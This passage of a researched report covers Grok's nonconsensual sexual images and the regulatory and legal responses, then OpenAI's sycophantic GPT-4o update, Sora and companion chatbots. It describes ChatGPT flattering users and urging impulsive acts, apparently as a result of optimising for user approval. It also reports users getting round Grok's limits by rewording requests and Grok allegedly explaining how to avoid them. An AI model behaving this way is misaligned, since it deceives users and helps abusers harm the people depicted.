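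The limits announced on 14 January restricted what the pictures could show. X said it would stop people creating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and other revealing clothes "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that the Grok app would do the same. Under this wording, Grok could still make such pictures wherever the company judged them lawful. Washington Post reporters tested the app after the announcement and found that users in the US could still make them. Ofcom had opened its case two days before the announcement, and the two national blocks had begun three or four days before it. California's investigation is a less likely cause of the limits, because it became news the same day and X could hardly have designed them that quickly.

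Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was also still supplying such pictures on X itself in February and March. In a notice dated 15 January, Ofcom (2026), which was then relying on what X had told it, called X's new measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

The third set of changes resulted from private talks with Apple. Apple described the talks in a letter of 30 January to Senators Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, which NBC News obtained and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* summarised. Apple had found that both X and Grok broke its rules on offensive content, and asked both teams for a plan to moderate what users could make. It then rejected an xAI update because the "changes didn't go far enough". After reviewing revised versions of both apps, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had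 not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. xAI made further changes, and Apple approved a later version as substantially improved.

Apple had reason to present itself as firm, because it was writing to senators who wanted it to act. Still, xAI could easily have disputed the rejections Apple described. The threat did not end the problem, since NBC News found that people could get round some of the restrictions by rewording their requests. Apple also kept both apps in its store throughout, so xAI never suffered the loss of income and new users that removal would have caused. xAI told NBC News that it strictly prohibits people from using its tools to undress anyone.

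### Why it is hard to credit one pressure

Because so many demands arrived together, the order of events is weak evidence of what caused each restriction. AsiaOne's report presents the paywall as a response to the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, although these came a day or two after it. The blocks may still have mattered, because a company can act on a threat before anyone carries it out. And a demand that arrived the day before a restriction may have had nothing to do with it.

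Pressures can also work together when none would be enough alone. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a feature is worth $12 million a year to a company. Three threats arrive one after another, and each adds an expected loss of $5 million. The company keeps the feature after the first two, which total $10 million, and drops it after the third brings the total to $15 million. An observer would credit the third threat, although it was no larger than the others and would not have been enough without them.

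The pressures on xAI were also connected. The senators pressed Apple, which then pressed xAI. If Apple acted partly because of the senators, they deserve part of the credit for its threat. Ofcom and the UK's data protection regulator kept in close contact, and the regulators were all reacting to much the same press coverage.

The form of each restriction is better evidence of what prompted it than its date. Limits that apply only where the images are illegal look like a response to national laws and regulators, since Apple's rules on offensive content do not depend on each country's criminal law. The paywall matches no regulator's demand, because an abusive picture does not become lawful when someone pays to make it. It looks more like a quick way to reduce the number of images in public view. The evidence is clearest for Apple, which rejected one particular product and approved it after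 xAI changed it. Apple's pressure also applied to the standalone app, and Ofcom had no power over illegal images made there.

A fall in the number of images doesn't prove that any restriction worked, either. Most of the requests ISD found on X came before 11 January, so interest was already dropping when X announced its limits on the 14th. The paywall may have caused the drop, but people may also have tired of the joke, and many who wanted to try the feature had already done so.

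### The regulators

Ofcom's case covers X but not xAI because the UK's Online Safety Act applies only to services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. When Grok posts an altered picture under a woman's photo on X, other users see it, so X has duties under the Act. Those duties do not apply if someone makes the same picture in the standalone Grok app and saves it to a phone. If the picture is pornographic, the provider must check users' ages, but age checks do not protect the woman in the picture. In February Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

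The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation on 3 February, and this one does include xAI. The office is examining whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they built in suitable safeguards.

Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information within a week of opening the case. In February and March it tested X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), its staff found that accounts without a verified age could, in certain conditions, see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X fixed this immediately, and on 14 October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from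 harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken the law.

X's quick fix shows that an open investigation can lead a company to make changes before it is fined. But the gap X fixed was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case, and closing it probably cost X little. The remaining investigation concerns X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still deciding whether it had grounds for a provisional finding against X, and it promised another update before the end of 2026. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For serious and continuing failures, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

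The European Commission is examining whether X broke EU law by building Grok into its service, and the case covers the spread of manipulated sexual images. When it opened the case in January, the Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised". Like Ofcom, it started from what happened on the social network, where researchers could see and count the images.

In the US, 35 attorneys general from states and territories wrote to xAI in January. They argued that the company had marketed permissive content as a selling point and that the ability to make nonconsensual sexual images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", as quoted in the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*. They acknowledged that xAI's recent limits seemed to have reduced the number of these images. Among other things, they demanded that xAI delete the existing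 images and act against the people who had made illegal ones. They also wanted every X user to be able to control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. Such a control would protect people without relying on Grok to recognise sexual requests, which users can disguise by rewording them. It would not help someone whose photo another person had copied from elsewhere.

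xAI had met some of the attorneys general before they sent the letter, and they thanked it for doing so, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a law firm's summary. A letter has no legal force by itself. But Oregon and Virginia both signed this one, and ten months later they sued.

### Private lawsuits, and xAI's own

People whose pictures Grok altered began suing in January. A class action filed in federal court in California on the 23rd accused xAI of choosing to "capitalize on" the demand for humiliating sexual images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In what appears to be the same case, four people are suing in San José under pseudonyms. Three use X and say Grok posted altered pictures of them in the first five days of January. The fourth learned in February that police had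 arrested her father on charges involving CSAM. She alleges he used Grok to turn photos of her as a child into sexual images, which he did not share on X. Her claim concerns the kind of private use that falls outside the duties Ofcom is enforcing against X.

The rulings so far have gone against xAI, but they are procedural and don't settle whether it is liable. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reported that on 30 July the judge found the plaintiffs' fear of retaliation reasonable and let them keep their names secret. xAI also asked to pause the case during related criminal proceedings, or to move it to northern Texas, where X's terms of service have required users to sue since November 2024. KQED reported that three judges in the same Californian district had already enforced that clause. But the judge refused both requests in late September, according to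 Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The refusal to pause the case brings the plaintiffs closer to being able to demand xAI's internal documents.

Another proposed class action, from August, alleges that xAI fed abusive outputs back into Grok's training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If this is true, the harm would extend beyond the original pictures, since each one might make the model better at producing others.

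On 18 November Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, sued xAI and X Corp. over pictures that Grok posted under a photo of her, including some that removed her hijab. She alleges that after she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Better limits on image editing would address only part of her claim, because it also covers how X handled her reports.

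xAI has gone to court too. When St. Clair sued it in New York, it sued her in Texas for breaking the terms of service by choosing the wrong court, and in August it asked a Texas judge to keep that suit alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as reported by Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. By late November it had brought at least three such cases against users.

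These suits may deter some people, and they support the company's argument that blame belongs to the user. But they are a weak safeguard, because xAI has to identify each person after the harm is done, whereas a refusal by Grok would prevent the picture from being made. There are also only a handful of suits, while Fontana and colleagues found hundreds of accounts making these requests in a single sample.

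The company has also challenged Minnesota's ban on sexually explicit deepfakes. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law while the challenge continues, although the US Justice Department had sided with the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

### The cases brought by Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon

Governments that sue under consumer protection law can argue that companies misled the public about their product, without relying on the claims of individual victims. Baltimore was the first to try this, on 24 March. It argued that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant (Insurance Journal, 2026). The city is seeking civil penalties and a court order against xAI, X and SpaceX (City of Baltimore, 2026).

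Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar suits on 23 November against SpaceX, X and xAI, which had by then become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Both states argue that the missing safeguards were directly linked to growth. Virginia alleges that Musk saw sexual content as a way to set a lagging product apart, and that the companies therefore removed protections that were standard in the industry. "For these defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," its lawyers wrote, as quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, made the same argument and pointed to "spicy mode" in a statement published in Duncan's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026).

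The states have not proved this theory. Their complaints draw heavily on press investigations, so where the complaints match The Washington Post's reporting, the states may only be repeating it. Virginia's best evidence is material that the companies published. In its instructions, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is under age. The company may have written those lines to stop Grok refusing innocent requests, since people often call adult women girls. But the lines would also make Grok more likely to comply when a request did concern a child, and a careful company would have tested for that.

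xAI advertised Grok as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other systems rejected, and "spicy mode" openly offered nudity. This marketing shows that xAI used permissive sexual content to attract customers, but not that it wanted them to undress strangers. Similarweb estimates that Grok grew by about 14% in December, a less dramatic rise than some coverage suggests. The Record, for example, writes that its user base "exploded overnight" that month.

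xAI's lawyers could also point to a tension in the states' argument, which is that the companies advertised weak limits and also deceived people about how strong the limits were. Both can be true if the companies told customers that Grok was daring and told regulators and the public that it was safe. The January announcements are therefore central to the case. Virginia alleges that X made false or misleading statements about stopping edits of real people, while the app and website still produced them. It also says the companies were slow to act when users openly traded prompts for getting round the limits. On this point the states do not have to show why the companies left the safeguards weak. They have to show that the companies' statements were misleading, and reporters' tests from that month bear directly on it. The states add that Grok can still make such images and even tells users how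 to avoid its limits.

SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that nonconsensual explicit images of real people have no place on X or in Grok. It said it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics" and called for the prosecution of people who try to create such material.

Both states want civil penalties, legal costs, the return of illegal profits and court orders to end the practices. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation it can prove, so the total would depend almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. A thousand violations would cost SpaceX $2.5 million, a trivial amount for the company. Two hundred thousand would cost $500 million, roughly what it has set aside for potential litigation losses of all kinds.

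Oregon wants the company to give up any profits it has made from the tool, according to *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026). In principle, this remedy takes away the gain that made a harmful feature worth keeping, but it may recover little money. The extra subscriptions that undressing brought in were probably worth a few million dollars a month at most, and if Grok costs more to run than it earns, the company could argue that it made no profit. If xAI's real gain was a higher valuation before the SpaceX merger, Oregon would have to persuade a court that this counts as profit too.

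## OpenAI: flattering answers, Sora and adult content

OpenAI has described a controlled test of the kind that is missing for Grok. The company gave randomly chosen users a version of ChatGPT that turned out to flatter people to a harmful degree. In the following year, OpenAI closed a video app that had topped Apple's charts and shelved a plan for erotic chat. Together, the three cases show in unusual detail how a company weighs growth against harm, though none involved a tool for undressing people.

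### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI explained how it happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

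In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them.

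Some invented numbers show how such a signal can change a model. Suppose an honest answer scores 9 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 8.6 to 7.2, if approval makes up 10% of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, 8 to 7, if approval makes up half. OpenAI believes something similar happened when several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

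OpenAI then had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users and compares their ratings and behaviour. The people who got the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers who tried it thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, relying on the automated tests and the A/B test, and later called this "the wrong call".

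The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that staff called the winning version in the A/B test HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. This is evidence about retention from a randomised test, but the size of the increase is not public. HH also differed from the old version in other ways, such as how it used memory and recent information, so the test can't show how much of the increase came from flattery.

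Users complained as soon as everyone had the update. One person asked, as a joke, about opening a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, though no regulator, court or app store had forced it to.

The complaints don't contradict the test, because an average rating can rise even if a minority of users strongly dislike a change. The people who post about a chatbot are also not a random sample of its users. Someone may like flattery in a single answer but find it annoying after several days. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

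OpenAI also gave up less in the rollback than it seemed to, because it went back to a March version, known as GG, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding, and that the updates of early 2025 had increased use of ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the most obvious flattery within days, but did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

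### Targets for usage

By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In October he declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message, which four employees described to the Times, linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

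OpenAI told the newspaper that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return rate is a reasonable measure to track, since people do return to useful tools. But HH also had a higher return rate, and return rate alone doesn't show whether answers are better or just more flattering. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems like sycophancy even when A/B results looked good, but a growth target makes that promise harder to keep.

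The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases do not show that flattery caused each crisis. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who are already lonely or distressed may use chatbots more.

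### Experiments on flattery and return use

Academic researchers have tested flattery separately from other changes to a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided either with them or with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to support or to criticise their actions. Afterwards everyone rated how right they felt, how willing they were to apologise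 or make amends, and how likely they were to use the same source of advice again.

The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends | Likely to return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
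| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher with the flattering chatbot. Trust in its competence rose by 8% and trust in its morals by 9%. The effects on judgement were smaller than in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts.

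The comparison probably overstates how much people want flattery. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. The study had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval.

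The experiments also measured what people said after one session that they would do, not whether they came back, so the paper's statement that flattery "drives engagement" goes beyond its evidence. OpenAI's test measured actual returns but did not isolate flattery. Together, the two kinds of evidence make up for some of each other's weaknesses and make it likely that flattery increases retention. Neither measured whether flattery attracts new users.

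They are much weaker evidence about features that people use to abuse others. People can prefer flattery without recognising it, and participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", but someone who asks Grok to undress a stranger knows what they are asking for. The popularity of flattery is therefore almost no help in estimating how many people want such pictures, or how many would leave if Grok refused to make them.

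User feedback is also less likely to reveal when people use a tool to abuse others. OpenAI learned about the flattery quickly because the people receiving it complained. A woman whose photo is altered may never have used the tool, so its ratings and return rates wouldn't reflect her objection. An A/B test of an undressing feature could look like a success because it would count only the people who asked for the pictures.

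### Sora's rise and closure

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an app where people could make short AI videos, insert themselves into them and share them in a feed like TikTok's. Its loose early limits let users make videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu, and deepfakes of Altman flooded the app in October, according to ForkLog. ICAI's *OpenAI's Sora App Surpasses 1 Million Downloads in Under Five Days* lists complaints about copyright, deepfakes and videos of dead people. OpenAI tightened its restrictions after the problems with copyrighted characters.

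At first, Sora was available by invitation only, on iPhones in the US and Canada. It still reached a million downloads in five days, according to Sherwood News. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated a much lower 627,000 in the first week, as reported in *Sora's first week on iOS in the US was nearly as big*. That estimate may have been too low, but it still put Sora slightly ahead of ChatGPT's first week on iPhones, which brought 606,000 downloads in the US alone.

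The later monthly figures also come from Appfigures, but two reports of its data disagree about December. The second report is Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* (2026).

| Month | iPhone, Sherwood News | Android, Sherwood News | Both, Sherwood News | Both, Neowin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 2.7 million | not yet available | 2.7 million | 2.5 million |
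| November 2025 | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 3.3 million | 3.2 million |
| December 2025 | 1.5 million | 1.7 million | 3.2 million | 2.2 million |
| January 2026 | – | – | – | 1.2 million |

The iPhone column is the best guide to interest in the autumn, because the Android launch in November brought in people who could not have downloaded the app before. iPhone downloads fell by about 30% in November and another 21% in December. The new restrictions could have contributed, since OpenAI introduced them during this period and some people had surely come for the famous characters. But tightening the rules once would normally cause one drop, and downloads fell again in January, by 45% from December according to Neowin. A decline this long fits fading novelty better. Monthly totals are too coarse to show whether downloads also dropped suddenly when the rules changed.

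An agreement with Disney might have provided a better test of whether people left because they could no longer use famous characters. If they had, some should have returned when the characters did. ForkLog reports that the agreement allowed users to make videos with the studio's characters from December, and that downloads did not rise. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes a licence that "would have allowed" such videos and that collapsed when Sora closed, so it is unclear how much users could ever do with it. The agreement also would not have covered SpongeBob or Pikachu, which don't belong to Disney.

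People who already had the app were also losing interest. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora grew to about a million users, fell quickly to around 500,000 and never recovered. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports that the data firm Sensor Tower counted 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. The Journal's figure is probably for a shorter period, such as a day. If so, most monthly users opened Sora only occasionally. A Chinese rival, Kling AI, already had 7.8 million monthly users.

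OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would close Sora. Cost explains that decision better than the restrictions do. The Journal put the cost of running the app at about $1 million a day. PetaPixel's opinion piece *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI's Juvenile Culture* (2026) puts it at $15 million a day and gives total revenue as $1.4 million. Even at the lower estimate, computing for Sora's six months would have cost about $175 million, and revenue would have covered less than 1% of that.

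With 500,000 users, $1 million a day comes to $2 per user per day. Under the earlier decision rule, the margin per user was negative, so attracting more users with looser rules would have increased the loss. Growth still had some value in attracting partners, since Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney had paid none of it when the deal collapsed.

OpenAI also had more profitable uses for its chips. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and other productive uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Staff also worried about harm, fearing that low-quality videos would damage the brand. But nothing in the reporting suggests that complaints about deepfakes would have led OpenAI to close a profitable app.

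In the week after the announcement, Kling's weekly users rose by 4% to 2.6 million. This is weak evidence that people moved from Sora to Kling, because OpenAI had not yet set a closing date and the rise could be ordinary growth. Closing an app also does nothing about the videos people have already made with it. Civil-society critics said OpenAI had left people harmed by Sora without redress, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026).

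### The adult mode that OpenAI put off

Altman talked about the commercial appeal of sexual features before OpenAI planned any. In an August 2025 podcast, transcribed in 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*, he said there were things OpenAI could do that would "really juice growth or revenue" but would conflict with users' long-term interests. Asked for an example, he said OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. xAI had by then released one, an anime companion called Ani.

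Two months later Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He justified this with the principle "treat adult users like adults" and wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". The announcement came in the same month as Turley's Code Orange and, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT.

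The timing makes a growth motive plausible, but no published document shows that OpenAI planned erotica to meet its usage target. Altman hadn't strictly reversed himself, since the plan was for written erotica rather than an avatar. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the planned mode would be limited in this way. That would have ruled out fake nudes of real people, so the main risks were to users, particularly children who got past the age check.

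OpenAI first planned to launch its adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In March it delayed the mode again, saying it wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now" (Android Authority, 2026). Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

One obstacle was that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and engineers found it difficult to reverse this selectively. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

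Age checks were a bigger problem. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of requiring identity documents. The Journal reported that at one point the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that error rate, the system would have classed some 12 million of them as adults. Most of those might never have asked for erotica, but if 1% had, that would be 120,000 children a week.

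All eight of OpenAI's outside advisers on well-being had warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had listed them among its main business risks in a document for investors.

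Two people told the Financial Times that some investors thought the feature had a "relatively small upside" compared with the risk to OpenAI's reputation. TechSpot (2026) links their concern to the trouble over Grok a few weeks earlier. If Grok's trouble did influence them, the pressure on xAI also discouraged a competitor that had not yet released its own feature.

The small upside partly reflects OpenAI's size. ChatGPT already had 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers, and the company was trying to attract business customers. Erotica could add only modestly to those numbers, and a scandal could put the rest of the business at risk. A smaller chatbot company with fewer business customers has more to gain and less to lose from the same feature, which may be why xAI judged it differently.

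Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios he would see the retreat first as "a pure business decision", because a company does not want to scare off potential investors with legal or political uncertainty. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. Both explanations can be true, because public pressure creates some of the uncertainty that investors dislike. OpenAI's wider shift to business products probably explains why it retreated in March, the same week it closed Sora. The age-check errors would have been a good reason to wait anyway.

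OpenAI has not formally abandoned the idea. It told the Financial Times it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In early September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

Meanwhile, in August OpenAI began introducing a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers and trying to enrol them automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Automatic enrolment depends on recognising who is under age, which the adult mode's age checks had failed to do.

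## Companion chatbots: Replika, Character.AI and Meta

Companion apps sell something close to the emotional dependence that OpenAI's advisers feared. A companion chatbot keeps playing the same character, such as a friend, a partner or a cartoon hero, and users come back to it day after day. Replika charged directly for erotic chat. Character.AI and Meta had more to gain from the hours that people, many of them teenagers, spent talking to their chatbots.

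### Replika removes erotic chat

Replika, an app from the US company Luka, offered basic conversation for free. Erotic role-play was available only to subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

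Some Replika users did not want romantic or sexual content. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, includes complaints that the app used such content to push people towards premium features. One reviewer had downloaded it to talk about personal problems. The reviews can't show how many people paid as a result, but they suggest that sexual content served as advertising as well as a paid feature.

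On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because the chatbot's inappropriate replies put children and emotionally vulnerable people at risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued provisional order banning Luka/Replika from processing Italian users' data*. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and didn't block people who said they were underage. Luka had 20 days to respond and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, according to Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*.

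Luka strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for adults worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". The order covered only Italy, so Luka went further than it had to, perhaps because regulators across the EU enforce the same data protection law.

To measure the reaction, De Freitas's team collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Reddit's Replika communities in January and February 2023. The team then used language models to classify the tone of each post.

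| Average posts a day | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Positive | 24 | 60 |
| Negative | 23 | 141 |

After the removal, negative posts on Reddit rose from about a quarter of the total to more than a third. The daily share of negative posts rose by 12 percentage points more than in the same weeks of 2022, which the researchers used to check for a seasonal pattern. It also rose by 15 points more than after a different Replika update in June 2023. The removal almost certainly caused the anger and sadness on Reddit, but upset people are more likely to post, and the data don't show how many subscribers cancelled.

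The same team asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Replika's chief executive helped recruit them through the app's official channels, so they were probably more attached than most users.

*Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on Reddit, found that sexual role-play was the main topic of less than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots, while companionship and romance each accounted for about six times as many. The study probably understates sexual use, because some of these communities ban explicit posts and each post was given only one topic. Still, the finding helps explain why the reaction was so broad. Many users felt that Luka had changed their companion's personality, and even free users, who had never had erotic role-play, complained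 about this.

### Who got it back

On 21 March 2023, Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* reported that Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, was still saying the app no longer allowed adult content. Three days later, Luka let everyone who had joined before 1 February return to their old companion, including the erotic role-play. Newer users didn't get that choice.

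Treating existing and new users differently helped Replika keep subscribers at the expense of attracting new ones. Existing subscribers could cancel or demand refunds, while future customers had no companion to lose. In one of the surveys by De Freitas and colleagues, 72% of participants paid monthly, so they could leave quickly. Kuyda said the decision was meant to make up for the hurt the change had caused. She may well have been sincere, since Reddit moderators had been posting links to suicide hotlines. Without cancellation figures, nobody can tell how much of the decision came from that concern and how much from fear of losing revenue.

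Within seven weeks, Luka gave in to customers and restored erotic chat for earlier users, before it had a reliable way to keep children out. The Garante took until 2025 to fine Luka €5 million. It confirmed that Replika had no age checks when the regulator issued its order, and Garante technicians still found faults in the checks Luka had added since.

### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Character.AI, a start-up that former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets people create characters and talk to ones made by others. In mid-2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it had 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting. The Decoder compared this with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram.

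Most users were Generation Z or younger. Sherwood News reported Similarweb's estimate that 52% of US visitors to the website were aged 18 to 24, twice ChatGPT's share. Similarweb doesn't publish figures for under-18s. None of these figures measures how much of the chat was sexual or romantic.

Character.AI said its platform was safe for users aged 13 and over, but reporters found many characters devoted to suicide, one of which discouraged a tester from contacting a crisis line (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

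Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after turning 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbots' intimate conversations with Sewell amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and had caused his death. She also accused the company of deliberately targeting children and failing to take reasonable care of them, according to Tech Policy Press.

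Garcia's lawyers framed much of this as a design claim. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed.

Product liability traditionally covers physical goods, so Conway first had to decide whether an app can be a "product". She held that it can where the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. On this reasoning, Garcia could sue over missing age checks or characters that pose as real people, but not over ideas the characters expressed.

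The company also argued that the US Constitution protects chatbots' words as free speech. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the words are speech "at this stage", though she accepted that users may have a right to receive them, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The company said it cared deeply about users' safety. Conway also allowed claims against Google over its alleged part in developing the technology. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough to meet the legal standard, MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported.

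Critics thought the ruling went too far. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis of the constitutional question cursory. Design and expression are hard to separate in a chatbot, because a flirtatious manner is both a setting the company chose and a series of sentences, though the distinction is much easier to draw for age checks. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that such suits might eventually "extinguish the AI industry".

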